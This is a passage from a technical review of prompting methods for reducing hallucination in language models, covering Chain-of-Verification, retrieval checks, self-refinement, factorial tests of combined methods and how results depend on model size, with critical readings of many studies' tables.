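Chen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Factuality with Explicit Working Memory*, ran the factor+revise version of Chain-of-Verification on two sizes of Llama 3.1 as a baseline for their own method. They measured the share of claims that were supported and whether each answer contained enough supported claims. Chain-of-Verification shortened the answers, so a high share of claims were supported, but the answers contained far fewer claims. This is the same trade-off as in the 2023 lists, though these models write much longer answers.

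Tie and colleagues tested the method in their comparison of correction methods. It raised average accuracy by 2.3 percentage points on HotpotQA and lowered it by 1.4 points on commonsense questions. Each test had only about 100 questions, so either change could be due to chance. Asking for step-by-step reasoning in a single call raised the HotpotQA score by 2.5 points. The method did better on maths and on GPQA (up 18.9 points), but the GPQA gain is measured from the same implausibly low starting score as Self-Refine's.

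The most recent test found almost no benefit. Polat, Kurban and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning*, tested Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek v4 Pro and Qwen3-235B on facts about chemicals and materials. They used four calls per prompt, as in the two-step version. The table gives the share of stated values that were wrong, pooled over the four models.

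| Fact | Draft only | Chain-of-Verification |
|---|---|---|
| Molecular formula | 21.7% | 18.8% |
| Crystal symmetry (space group) | 5.8% | 6.0% |
| Energy of forming a compound | 31.3% | 29.5% |

Polat and colleagues conclude that the method didn't help. The drop in errors for molecular formulas may be real, but if so, the check removed only about one error in eight.

The method may not work well for these facts. When checking a list of politicians, "Where was Hillary Clinton born?" is easier than the original request, because the model no longer has to search its memory for names that fit. But if the draft's main claim is a molecular formula, the obvious verification question is "What is the formula of this compound?", which is no easier than the original. The same would be true of Ilse Varga's birthplace. Chain-of-Verification is therefore more promising for lists and long answers than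 for a question about a single fact.

In *Does Less Hallucination Mean Less Creativity?*, Banerjee, Wangsajaya and colleagues (December 2025) applied Chain-of-Verification to programming problems and stories, using Llama, Mistral and Qwen models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They measured creativity but not whether the method reduced hallucination. In the programming task, they measured the share of techniques in a solution that no human solution had used. This share rose by up to about 12.5% for the smallest Llama model and by 2–4% for two larger models, while Mistral's results went both up and down. The share of correct solutions that met all the constraints hardly changed. The study suggests that developers can use the method on creative tasks without making the output more uniform, but it doesn't show any trade-off between creativity and factual accuracy.

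### Simulated evidence and real retrieval

Some variants add sources to the final answer. *Enhancing Factual Accuracy and Citation Generation in LLMs via Multi-Stage Self-Verification* (García, Shi and Feng, 2025) proposes VeriFact-CoT, in which the model writes verification questions about its draft and then "simulates" a search by writing evidence from memory, with a plausible source for each claim. The model puts those sources into the answer as citations. In the paper's example about the War of the Spanish Succession, it cites an *Encyclopaedia Britannica* article for the date of Charles II of Spain's death.

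A simulated search cannot support a citation, because a citation implies that a particular work contains the claim, and neither the model nor the program has opened the work. Even if the article exists and gives the right date, the claim still rests only on the model's memory. Each citation is also a new claim that can be wrong, so an answer with ten facts and ten simulated citations contains twenty claims to check, yet it looks more trustworthy than the ten facts alone. García and colleagues acknowledge that the model can invent both evidence and sources at this step.

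Their paper reports that factual accuracy rose from 72% to 83%, but its introduction describes the findings as "our fabricated experimental results". Even if the wording is a mistake, nobody should rely on those numbers. A model's suggested sources could still be useful as search terms if a program then fetches each work and finds a passage supporting the claim.

*Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Joseph, 2025) describes CoVe-RAG+, a system for engineering documents. The system retrieves standards and design files, drafts an answer from them, and then uses the same documents to answer a verification question about each claim. If its confidence in an answer is low, it retrieves more documents and tries again. It flags for the user any claim it can't verify. This is a sensible design because the answers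 don't depend on the model's memory alone.

The published results don't show how well the combined system works. Joseph's main table gives three scores for each of three systems, and all nine numbers also appear in the 2023 paper, where they describe other tasks and models. For example, Joseph gives factual scores of 55.9 for ordinary Chain-of-Verification, 60.8 for retrieval alone and 71.4 for the combined system. In the 2023 paper, these are the scores for biographies written by Llama 65B with no check, with the joint version of Chain-of-Verification and with the factor+revise version. Joseph's reported 28% gain matches the increase from 55.9 to 71.4. Nine matches are very unlikely to be chance, so the table can't count as an independent test.

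### False beliefs that survive the check

Suppose a model learned from several incorrect web pages that Ilse Varga was born in Vienna. It writes "Vienna" in its draft and answers "Vienna" again when asked for her birthplace in a new chat. The prompt for the final call then includes "another source" that agrees with the draft, so the false claim looks better supported than it did before the check.

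If the model has no record of Varga and is guessing, the separate question is more likely to help. The model may write Budapest in the draft and Szeged in the new chat. The disagreement is a good reason to delete the claim, though it doesn't reveal the right answer.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured how well different checks find errors that a model repeats. They took questions that a model had answered wrongly and asked each one 15 more times. If all the answers had the same meaning, they called the error self-consistent. In the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, larger models made about as many self-consistent errors as smaller models, or slightly more, but far fewer errors of other kinds.

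They then tested how often each check rated a wrong answer as more doubtful than a right one, where 50% is chance. A check that measured how much repeated answers differed scored 82–92% on the errors that varied, but only 36–54% on the self-consistent ones. Asking the model whether its answer was true worked a little better on self-consistent errors, at 53–75%. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) found a similar problem in models trained to follow instructions. More than 68% of one group of highly confident errors persisted through ten repeated attempts, and agreement between the attempts was hardly better than chance at telling confident errors from confident right answers.

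These tests repeat the same question, whereas Chain-of-Verification asks a different one. A model might put Clinton on the list every time and still answer "Chicago" whenever it is asked where she was born, so the method may catch some errors that the model makes consistently. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, showed that models can be confidently wrong even when they know the correct answer. *HACK* (2025) found that 9–43% of hallucinations about facts a model knows occur with high certainty, depending on the model, the prompt and the measure of certainty. A well-chosen separate question might still elicit the right answer in such cases.

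Other requests to reconsider seem to do little against errors that models make with high confidence. *Delusions of Large Language Models* (2025) found that self-reflection didn't reduce these errors effectively. Models told to decline questions they couldn't answer also did so less often for these errors than for ordinary hallucinations.

Sending the verification questions to a different model may help. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. *Verify when Uncertain* (2025) found that comparing a model's answers with those of a second model improved error detection, even when the second model was weaker. Neither study tested this as part of Chain-of-Verification. A disagreement between two models doesn't show which one is right, so the program would need a rule for handling it, such as deleting the claim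 or looking it up.

### What a lookup adds

Polat and colleagues also tested external feedback, using a program that extracts values from a draft and compares them with public databases. If a value is wrong, the program gives the model the correct value and prompts it to answer again. This reduced the error rate for molecular formulas from 22% to 4%. Across all the tasks, the method used an average of 1.75 model calls per prompt. When the program flagged an error, the model corrected it 80–97% of the time, depending on the kind of fact.

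Giving the models the correct value mattered more than warning them of a possible error. For the energy of forming a compound, the database check caught only 19% of the errors. Adding a second check, which flagged an answer when repeated attempts disagreed, raised the share caught to about 94%, but the error rate didn't fall. The second check could only flag a possible error, and just 46% of the answers that the models rewrote after such a flag were correct. It also flagged 94% of Claude Sonnet 5's correct answers.

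The average for molecular formulas combines very different results across models. Qwen3-235B's error rate fell from 46% to 1% and DeepSeek v4 Pro's from 20% to 2%. Claude Sonnet 5's went from 10% to 8%, and GPT-5.5, which had almost no errors to correct, went from 1% to 0%. Neither of these last two changes was statistically significant.

Looking facts up before drafting can work better still. Retrieving each compound's record first and putting it in the prompt left 0.2% of the stated formulas wrong, compared with 4% when the program checked the draft afterwards. Every compound in the test was in the database, which made retrieval easy. For crystals, the same kind of search found only 21% of the materials, and the error rate barely changed. Checking afterwards needed about a third as many lookups for formulas, so it makes sense when lookups must be limited.

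The reference value and the answer have to describe the same quantity. For the band gap, an electrical property of materials, the database held computed values while the models gave experimental ones. A simple comparison flagged 116 answers as errors, but 107 of them were correct.

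## Combining the methods, and how results depend on model size

A developer can tell a model to abstain when unsure, make it reason before it answers, and then have it review its draft. If the combination reduces unsupported claims, one part may have produced the entire gain while another only used more tokens or did harm. Testing each part alone doesn't show how much it contributes to the combination, because a method that helps alone may do nothing when combined with another.

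### The eight-arm test

Each of the three methods can be on or off, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations, or arms. The tester runs all eight on the same questions, with the same model and grader.

| Arm | Instruction to abstain | Step-by-step reasoning | Self-refinement | Model calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Off | Off | Off | 1 |
| 2 | On | Off | Off | 1 |
| 3 | Off | On | Off | 1 |
| 4 | On | On | Off | 1 |
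| 5 | Off | Off | On | 3 |
| 6 | On | Off | On | 3 |
| 7 | Off | On | On | 3 |
| 8 | On | On | On | 3 |

For a reasoning model, "on" and "off" refer to the reasoning setting, not to a phrase in the prompt. In the arms that use the instruction to abstain, every call should include it. If the revision prompt omits it, the model may replace "I don't know" with a guess.

Huang and colleagues found that a majority vote among three answers can raise accuracy without any self-criticism, so the arms without self-refinement should use three calls and take a vote. The winning answer may be "I don't know". Voting doesn't work for long answers, because no two are alike. For those, the tester can at least report the number of calls and the amount of text generated, including any reasoning.

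Suppose the instruction and the reasoning give these hallucination rates (wrong answers ÷ all questions) in an invented test without self-refinement:

| | No reasoning | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 40% | 34% |
| Instruction | 20% | 22% |

Reasoning removes 6 points of error without the instruction and adds 2 points with it. The difference between those two effects is the interaction:

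interaction = rate with both − rate with reasoning only − rate with instruction only + rate with neither

Here it is 22 − 34 − 20 + 40 = 8 points. If the effects added up, the two methods together would give 14%. A tester who compared only the bare prompt and the combined methods would see a fall from 40% to 22% and recommend using both, although the instruction alone gives 20%. This pattern is plausible, since longer reasoning made gpt-oss-20b answer questions that it had previously declined.

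The same calculation is necessary for the number of right answers, which an instruction to abstain usually reduces. In an eight-arm test, estimating an interaction takes about four times as many questions as estimating the average effect of one method with the same precision. An apparent interaction can also mean only that there was little error left to remove. For example, if the instruction has already cut the error rate to 4%, reasoning cannot reduce it by another 6 points.

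Moon's data include a four-arm test of this kind for the stated threshold and the reply-format line. If the effects of the two added up, the small models would have declined 70% of the questions when the prompt contained both. They declined 91%, an interaction of 21 points.

### Published packages

*HalluClean* (Zhao and Zhang, 2026) combines a task description, step-by-step reasoning and revision. The model plans how to check a text, carries out the plan, decides whether the text contains a hallucination and, if so, rewrites it using its own analysis. The texts came from existing test sets rather than the model's own drafts, so the study tests checking and editing more than self-refinement.

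They added the parts one at a time and measured how often GPT-3.5 judged a text correctly. Half the texts in each set were faulty, so guessing would score 50%.

| Task | Plain question | Task description added | Planning and reasoning added too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to questions | 59.3% | 59.0% | 66.5% |
| Dialogue | 66.0% | 67.8% | 69.3% |
| Summaries | 55.8% | 65.3% | 69.2% |
| Maths problems that may be unanswerable | 59.5% | 59.5% | 81.5% |
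| Pairs of texts that may conflict | 64.0% | 83.3% | 87.0% |

The task description produced most of the improvement for summaries and conflicting texts. For answers and maths problems, all of the improvement came when planning and reasoning were added. No condition included the reasoning without the description, so the results can't show whether the two interact. They also can't show what the revision step contributes, because the comparison ends at the judgement, before any revision.

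The accuracy figures don't show how much more often the model flagged answers as hallucinated under the full procedure. The published accuracy and F1 scores for question answering imply that GPT-3.5, when asked directly, flagged about 41 of the 200 hallucinated answers and 4 of the 200 correct ones. With the full procedure, it flagged about 141 hallucinated answers and 75 correct ones. If only 20% of answers were wrong, as might happen in ordinary use, it would flag about 141 wrong answers and 300 right ones out of every 1,000, and so would rewrite about two right answers for each wrong one.

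In one such false alarm, the question was which Lindsey Stirling video got 1.3 million views in one day. The model rejected the answer "Shatter Me" because that video now has more than 280 million views.

Zhao and Zhang report that the full procedure reduced GPT-3.5's hallucinations by 72.5% on the question-answering test. That is close to the share of hallucinated answers it flagged, about 70.5%, so they seem to have counted nearly every flagged answer as repaired. When they instead compared the revisions with the correct answers, only 25.5% were acceptable. These figures cover only the hallucinated answers, so they leave out any damage to the 75 correct ones.

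*Think More, Hallucinate Less* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares methods that generate different numbers of answers. Its method, HaluSearch, builds an answer sentence by sentence. At each step, the model writes ten possible next sentences and completes the answer five times from each, and GPT-4 scores the completions. This raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on one set of questions from 35.6% to 45.4%. A vote among 20 ordinary answers reached 35.0%, and letting GPT-4 pick the best of 20 reached 37.8%. The search allowed up to 20 rounds, or as many as 1,000 completions per question, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from searching by sentence and how much from generating many more answers.

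Freeman, Kicklighter and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Epistemic Stability*, tested five methods for industrial tasks at Trane Technologies, which makes heating and cooling equipment. They never combined the methods. Each had its own bare prompt for comparison, and four different tasks were spread over the five methods, so the scores don't rank the methods either. GPT-5-chat wrote both answers and then judged which was better in accuracy, clarity and directness. The judge preferred the answer with the method in this many of 100 runs:

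| Method | Better | Worse |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining each sensor reading in the supplied data | 100 | 0 |
| Splitting an incident report among four specialised calls | 80 | 1 |
| Supplying a glossary of abbreviations | 77 | 1 |
| Repeating the request until two answers are similar | 75 | 7 |
| Extracting the facts, then writing from them alone | 34 | 41 |

All 100 runs of a method used one prompt, so they show how stable the result is on that prompt but not whether it would hold for another.

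The last row shows how chaining calls can fail. The writing step received only the extracted facts, so requirements such as monitoring and documentation disappeared from the project plan. When Freeman and colleagues also gave that step the original request, it won 8 of 10 runs.

They also replaced the repeated requests with self-critique, in which the model names exactly three flaws and then fixes them. Self-critique won all 10 runs. If the true success rate were still 75%, ten wins out of ten would happen about one time in eighteen, so the evidence of improvement is weak. Requiring three flaws prevents an empty review, but if a draft has only one flaw, the model has to invent two.

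*Survey and analysis of hallucinations in large language models* (Anh-Hoang, Tran and Nguyen, 2025) compared five kinds of prompt, one at a time, on five open models. The average hallucination rate was 18.1% with step-by-step prompts and 38.3% with deliberately vague or misleading ones, such as one that asks about "the Swiss capital, which I think is Geneva". The gap therefore doesn't show how much step-by-step reasoning improves on an ordinary prompt. The sample step-by-step prompt is a bigger problem, because it contains the answer: "The capital is Bern." If the other step-by-step prompts also contained their answers, the 18.1% doesn't measure the effect of reasoning.

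### Reasoning under a strict instruction

Niimi (2026), in *Distortion Instead of Hallucination*, tested how reasoning affects a model's response to an instruction that is hard to satisfy. The prompt asked for ten famous peer-reviewed journal articles on each of 25 computer science topics, although much of the best-known work on these topics appeared at conferences or as preprints. The model had to fill in every field, including volume and page numbers, and could not add an explanation. Twenty students then looked up the 250 records from each arm, and Niimi checked their results.

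| | GPT-5.2, no reasoning | GPT-5.2, reasoning | Gemini 3 Flash, minimal reasoning | Gemini 3 Flash, high reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real work, but not a journal article | 74.8% | 13.2% | 66.0% | 26.0% |
| Real work, altered to look like a journal article | 4.8% | 10.8% | 6.8% | 12.8% |
| Invented work | 8.0% | 10.8% | 6.0% | 12.0% |
| Any record with a wrong detail or an invented work | 44.0% | 33.6% | 36.8% | 50.8% |

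Without reasoning, the models mostly ignored the instruction and listed conference papers. With reasoning, they followed it much more often but also altered more records. For example, one model listed a NeurIPS conference paper as an IEEE journal article, with a made-up issue number and pages. Many of the invented works were surveys, whose titles are easy to make up for any topic.

Niimi describes this as trading honest violations for distortions that are harder to detect. That is true of some records, but reasoning also had a large benefit. If the categories in the first three rows don't overlap, the share of records that are real journal articles rose from about 12% to 65% for GPT-5.2 and from 21% to 49% for Gemini. Overall, reasoning reduced the share of faulty records for GPT-5.2 but increased it for Gemini (last row).

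The rise in invented works for GPT-5.2, from 20 records to 27, could easily be due to chance. Niimi's significance tests treat the ten records in a list as independent, although the model wrote them together, so the other differences are less certain than the published p-values suggest.

This is half of an interaction test. The journal-only instruction was on in every arm, so the results can't show whether reasoning would cause the same alterations without it. The ban on leaving fields empty may have mattered even more. A full test would compare the original prompt with one like this, each with reasoning on and off:

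> List up to ten peer-reviewed journal articles on federated learning. If you know of fewer, list only those. If you are unsure of a journal, volume or page number, write "unknown".

Niimi recommends letting models abstain in this way but didn't test it. In the *AbstentionBench* tests, a system prompt describing when to abstain helped both ordinary and reasoning models, which is some reason to expect Niimi's recommendation to work here.

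### Errors that a later check can miss

An altered record is harder to catch than an invented one, because someone who searches for the title will find a real paper by the right authors and may stop there. A model that reviews the list could make the same mistake if it is prompted to check only whether each paper exists.

A better verification question asks for the detail that the instruction could distort, such as "Where was this paper published?" The model can often answer this correctly, since it listed many conference papers with the correct venue when it answered without reasoning. The question should go into a new chat without the journal-only instruction, which may otherwise distort the check as it did the draft.

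Reasoning can also weaken confidence-based checks, as it did for some of the models Yao and colleagues compared, so a threshold calibrated on direct answers may fail when the model uses reasoning. A reviewer that reads the draft's reasoning is also at a disadvantage, because it is given an argument for the mistake it needs to catch.

Even when reasoning reduces the number of errors a model makes, more errors can remain after a check if the check catches a smaller share of them. Suppose a model gives 200 wrong answers without reasoning and the check catches 60% of them, leaving 80. With reasoning, the model gives only 140 wrong answers, but the check catches 35%, leaving 91. In an eight-arm test, the tester should therefore record the share of errors caught and the share of right answers flagged in each arm, as well as the final error rate.

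### The 2024 evidence that small models get worse

The idea that these methods work only on large models comes largely from Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *The Dawn After the Dark*. They built HaluEval 2.0, a set of 8,770 questions in five subject areas, and used 1,000 of them to compare prompts. They chose questions on which ChatGPT gave inconsistent answers, so the error rates are higher than in ordinary use. GPT-4 split each answer into factual statements and judged them. Its judgements agreed with human labels in 91.5–94.7% of cases, depending on the subject.

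The table gives the response-level rate, counting only false statements and not unverifiable ones. The "open" questions combine facts from Wikipedia.

| Model and prompt | Biomedicine | Finance | Science | Education | Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **ChatGPT**, basic prompt | 48.8% | 46.8% | 24.1% | 53.4% | 59.8% |
| More detailed description | 45.6% | 39.2% | 22.3% | 55.7% | 64.5% |
| Subject area stated | 51.0% | 42.2% | 26.1% | 53.8% | 61.8% |
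| Expert role | 52.5% | 44.7% | 26.1% | 54.3% | 60.9% |
| "Let's think step-by-step" | 46.6% | 41.3% | 24.6% | 53.1% | 56.9% |
| Examples with reasoning | 39.0% | 46.9% | 21.0% | 57.8% | 55.1% |
| **Llama 2 7B**, basic prompt | 69.1% | 69.4% | 49.3% | 71.5% | 77.4% |
| More detailed description | 68.0% | 74.4% | 42.5% | 76.2% | 79.4% |
| Subject area stated | 77.7% | 71.7% | 45.5% | 78.8% | 78.6% |
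| Expert role | 73.2% | 73.9% | 47.5% | 73.2% | 84.6% |
| "Let's think step-by-step" | 77.8% | 78.6% | 50.3% | 79.6% | 69.1% |
| Examples with reasoning | 71.2% | 73.6% | 48.0% | 70.7% | 71.9% |

Li and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning reduces hallucination in larger models like ChatGPT and increases it in smaller ones like Llama 2 7B, but their figures support a weaker claim. In biomedicine, ChatGPT's improvement was about four answers out of 200. Averaged over the five subjects, prompting for this reasoning lowered ChatGPT's hallucination rate by 2.1 points and raised Llama's by 3.8. Each average change has a margin of error of about four points if one treats the two runs as separate samples.

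Llama also improved by eight points on the open questions. When worked examples replaced the phrase, its average rate hardly changed, so the bare instruction may cause the harm, rather than reasoning itself.

More detailed descriptions helped both models in biomedicine and science but made both worse in education and on the open questions. Assigning an expert role or stating the subject area raised the error rate in 16 of 20 comparisons. These two additions helped ChatGPT only in finance and Llama only in science, although Li and colleagues write that they help in both fields.

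Some of the apparent gains came from answers with fewer claims. When ChatGPT was given examples it had written itself, the share of its answers to the open questions that contained any false statement fell from 59.8% to 29.2%, but the average share of false statements per answer stayed at about 18%.

Adding web search results reduced hallucination more than most of the prompts in the table did. In biomedicine, it cut the response-level rate from 48.8% to 24.0% for ChatGPT and from 69.1% to 45.1% for Llama.

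The team tested self-refinement on Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. Each model looked for errors in its answer and rewrote it if it found any, for up to five rounds. Only the 70-billion-parameter model improved, with large gains on the open questions and slight ones in finance and science. The two smaller models tended to doubt correct answers and replace them with wrong ones. This is better evidence for an effect of size than the comparison of Llama with ChatGPT, because the three models had similar training. However, the evidence covers only one family of models from 2023 and one review prompt.

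### Later tests of small models

Small models have since done better with step-by-step prompts. Cheng and colleagues tested the plain methods and their own on two models about the size of Llama 2 7B. They measured the share of correct answers on three English and three Chinese datasets. TruthfulQA, for example, contains questions that can lead a model to repeat a common misconception.

| Model and prompt | HaluEval-QA | TruthfulQA | SimpleQA | HalluQA | Chinese SimpleQA | ChineseFactEval |
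|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama 3.1 8B**, direct answer | 35.6% | 24.5% | 3.0% | 8.3% | 15.5% | 29.6% |
| Step by step | 36.8% | 33.5% | 4.0% | 6.8% | 19.5% | 32.0% |
| Self-Refine | 28.2% | 30.5% | 5.0% | 8.3% | 17.5% | 33.6% |
| **Qwen2 7B**, direct answer | 34.0% | 26.5% | 5.5% | 32.0% | 28.5% | 56.0% |
| Step by step | 35.6% | 38.0% | 4.5% | 33.5% | 29.0% | 54.4% |
| Self-Refine | 35.8% | 26.0% | 6.0% | 26.2% | 30.5% | 48.8% |

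Step-by-step reasoning raised both models' average scores by two or three points, mostly because of large gains on TruthfulQA. Self-Refine was less dependable, raising Llama's average by about one point, despite a drop of more than seven points on HaluEval-QA, and lowering Qwen's by about one and a half. So self-refinement can work in models with fewer than 70 billion parameters, but it isn't safe to assume that it will. In the *Med-HEAL* tests on hospital records, most of the models with 7 or 8 billion parameters improved with a procedure that included self-critique.

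These tests measured correct answers, not the number of false statements. A small model could get more final answers right while making more mistakes in its reasoning, and the method used by Li and colleagues would count those mistakes.

Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) report a far larger gain in *OnionEval*, but on a different kind of task. A model reads, for example, that a book describes tulips as generally black, while a reader called Mike thinks they are generally purple, and it has to say whether Mike is right. Llama 3.1 8B judged 98.5% of such facts correctly in isolation, but only 0.15% inside a story. Llama 3.1 70B scored 91.5% in isolation and 89.1% inside a story.

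With a step-by-step strategy, the 8-billion-parameter model's score rose to 69.5% and the smaller Llama 3.2 3B's to 74.9%. The 3B model's starting score is unclear because the paper gives both 0.9% and 23.9%. The paper also once calls this model "Llama3.2-8B", which makes the gain look like that of a larger model.

A score near zero on a yes-or-no question can't come from ignorance, since guessing would give about 50%. In the published template, Mike always holds the true view, so a model that tends to answer "no" would fail almost every time. Also, "yes" meant that a statement was wrong in the first question, but that Mike was right in the story. Replies that weren't clearly yes or no counted as errors. The original prompt included instructions both to think step by step and to reply only "yes" or "no". The gain may therefore come largely from letting the model write something before its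 answer.

Even so, the contrast suggests that in self-refinement, a small model may do better checking claims one at a time, as Chain-of-Verification does, than checking a whole draft. The small models had most of the facts but failed when a claim was embedded in a story. Supplying retrieved facts barely helped them, with scores of 5% and 7%.

### Separating size from training and task

A small model and a large one usually differ in more than their number of parameters. ChatGPT and Llama 2 7B, for example, came from different companies and had different training data and methods. In the tests by Anh-Hoang and colleagues, Mistral 7B had a lower average hallucination rate (25.8%) than the larger Llama 2 13B (31.3%). DeepSeek 67B had the lowest rate (23.2%), but it also differs from the other two in ways besides size.

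To isolate the effect of size, a tester needs several models from one family that had the same training. The Qwen3 models come close to this, and reasoning raised their accuracy at every size from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters. To isolate the effect of training, a tester can compare an old and a new model of similar size. Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B would make a suitable pair, but the studies that tested them used different questions and measures, so the newer model's better results can't confidently be credited to its training.

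A larger model may be better at criticising its answers, but it also has fewer errors to correct, so the most capable models can gain little from checking their own work. In the 2026 chemistry tests, for example, Chain-of-Verification barely reduced errors in a group of models that included GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.

Whether a stronger model still benefits from a method can depend on the task. In Zhao and Zhang's tests, the full HalluClean procedure raised GPT-3.5's accuracy at judging answers to questions by 7 points, but raised that of the stronger DeepSeek-V3 by only 0.2. On maths problems that might be unanswerable, both models gained about 22 points. A developer who moves to a new model should at least repeat the comparison with and without each method, on the task that the system will perform.
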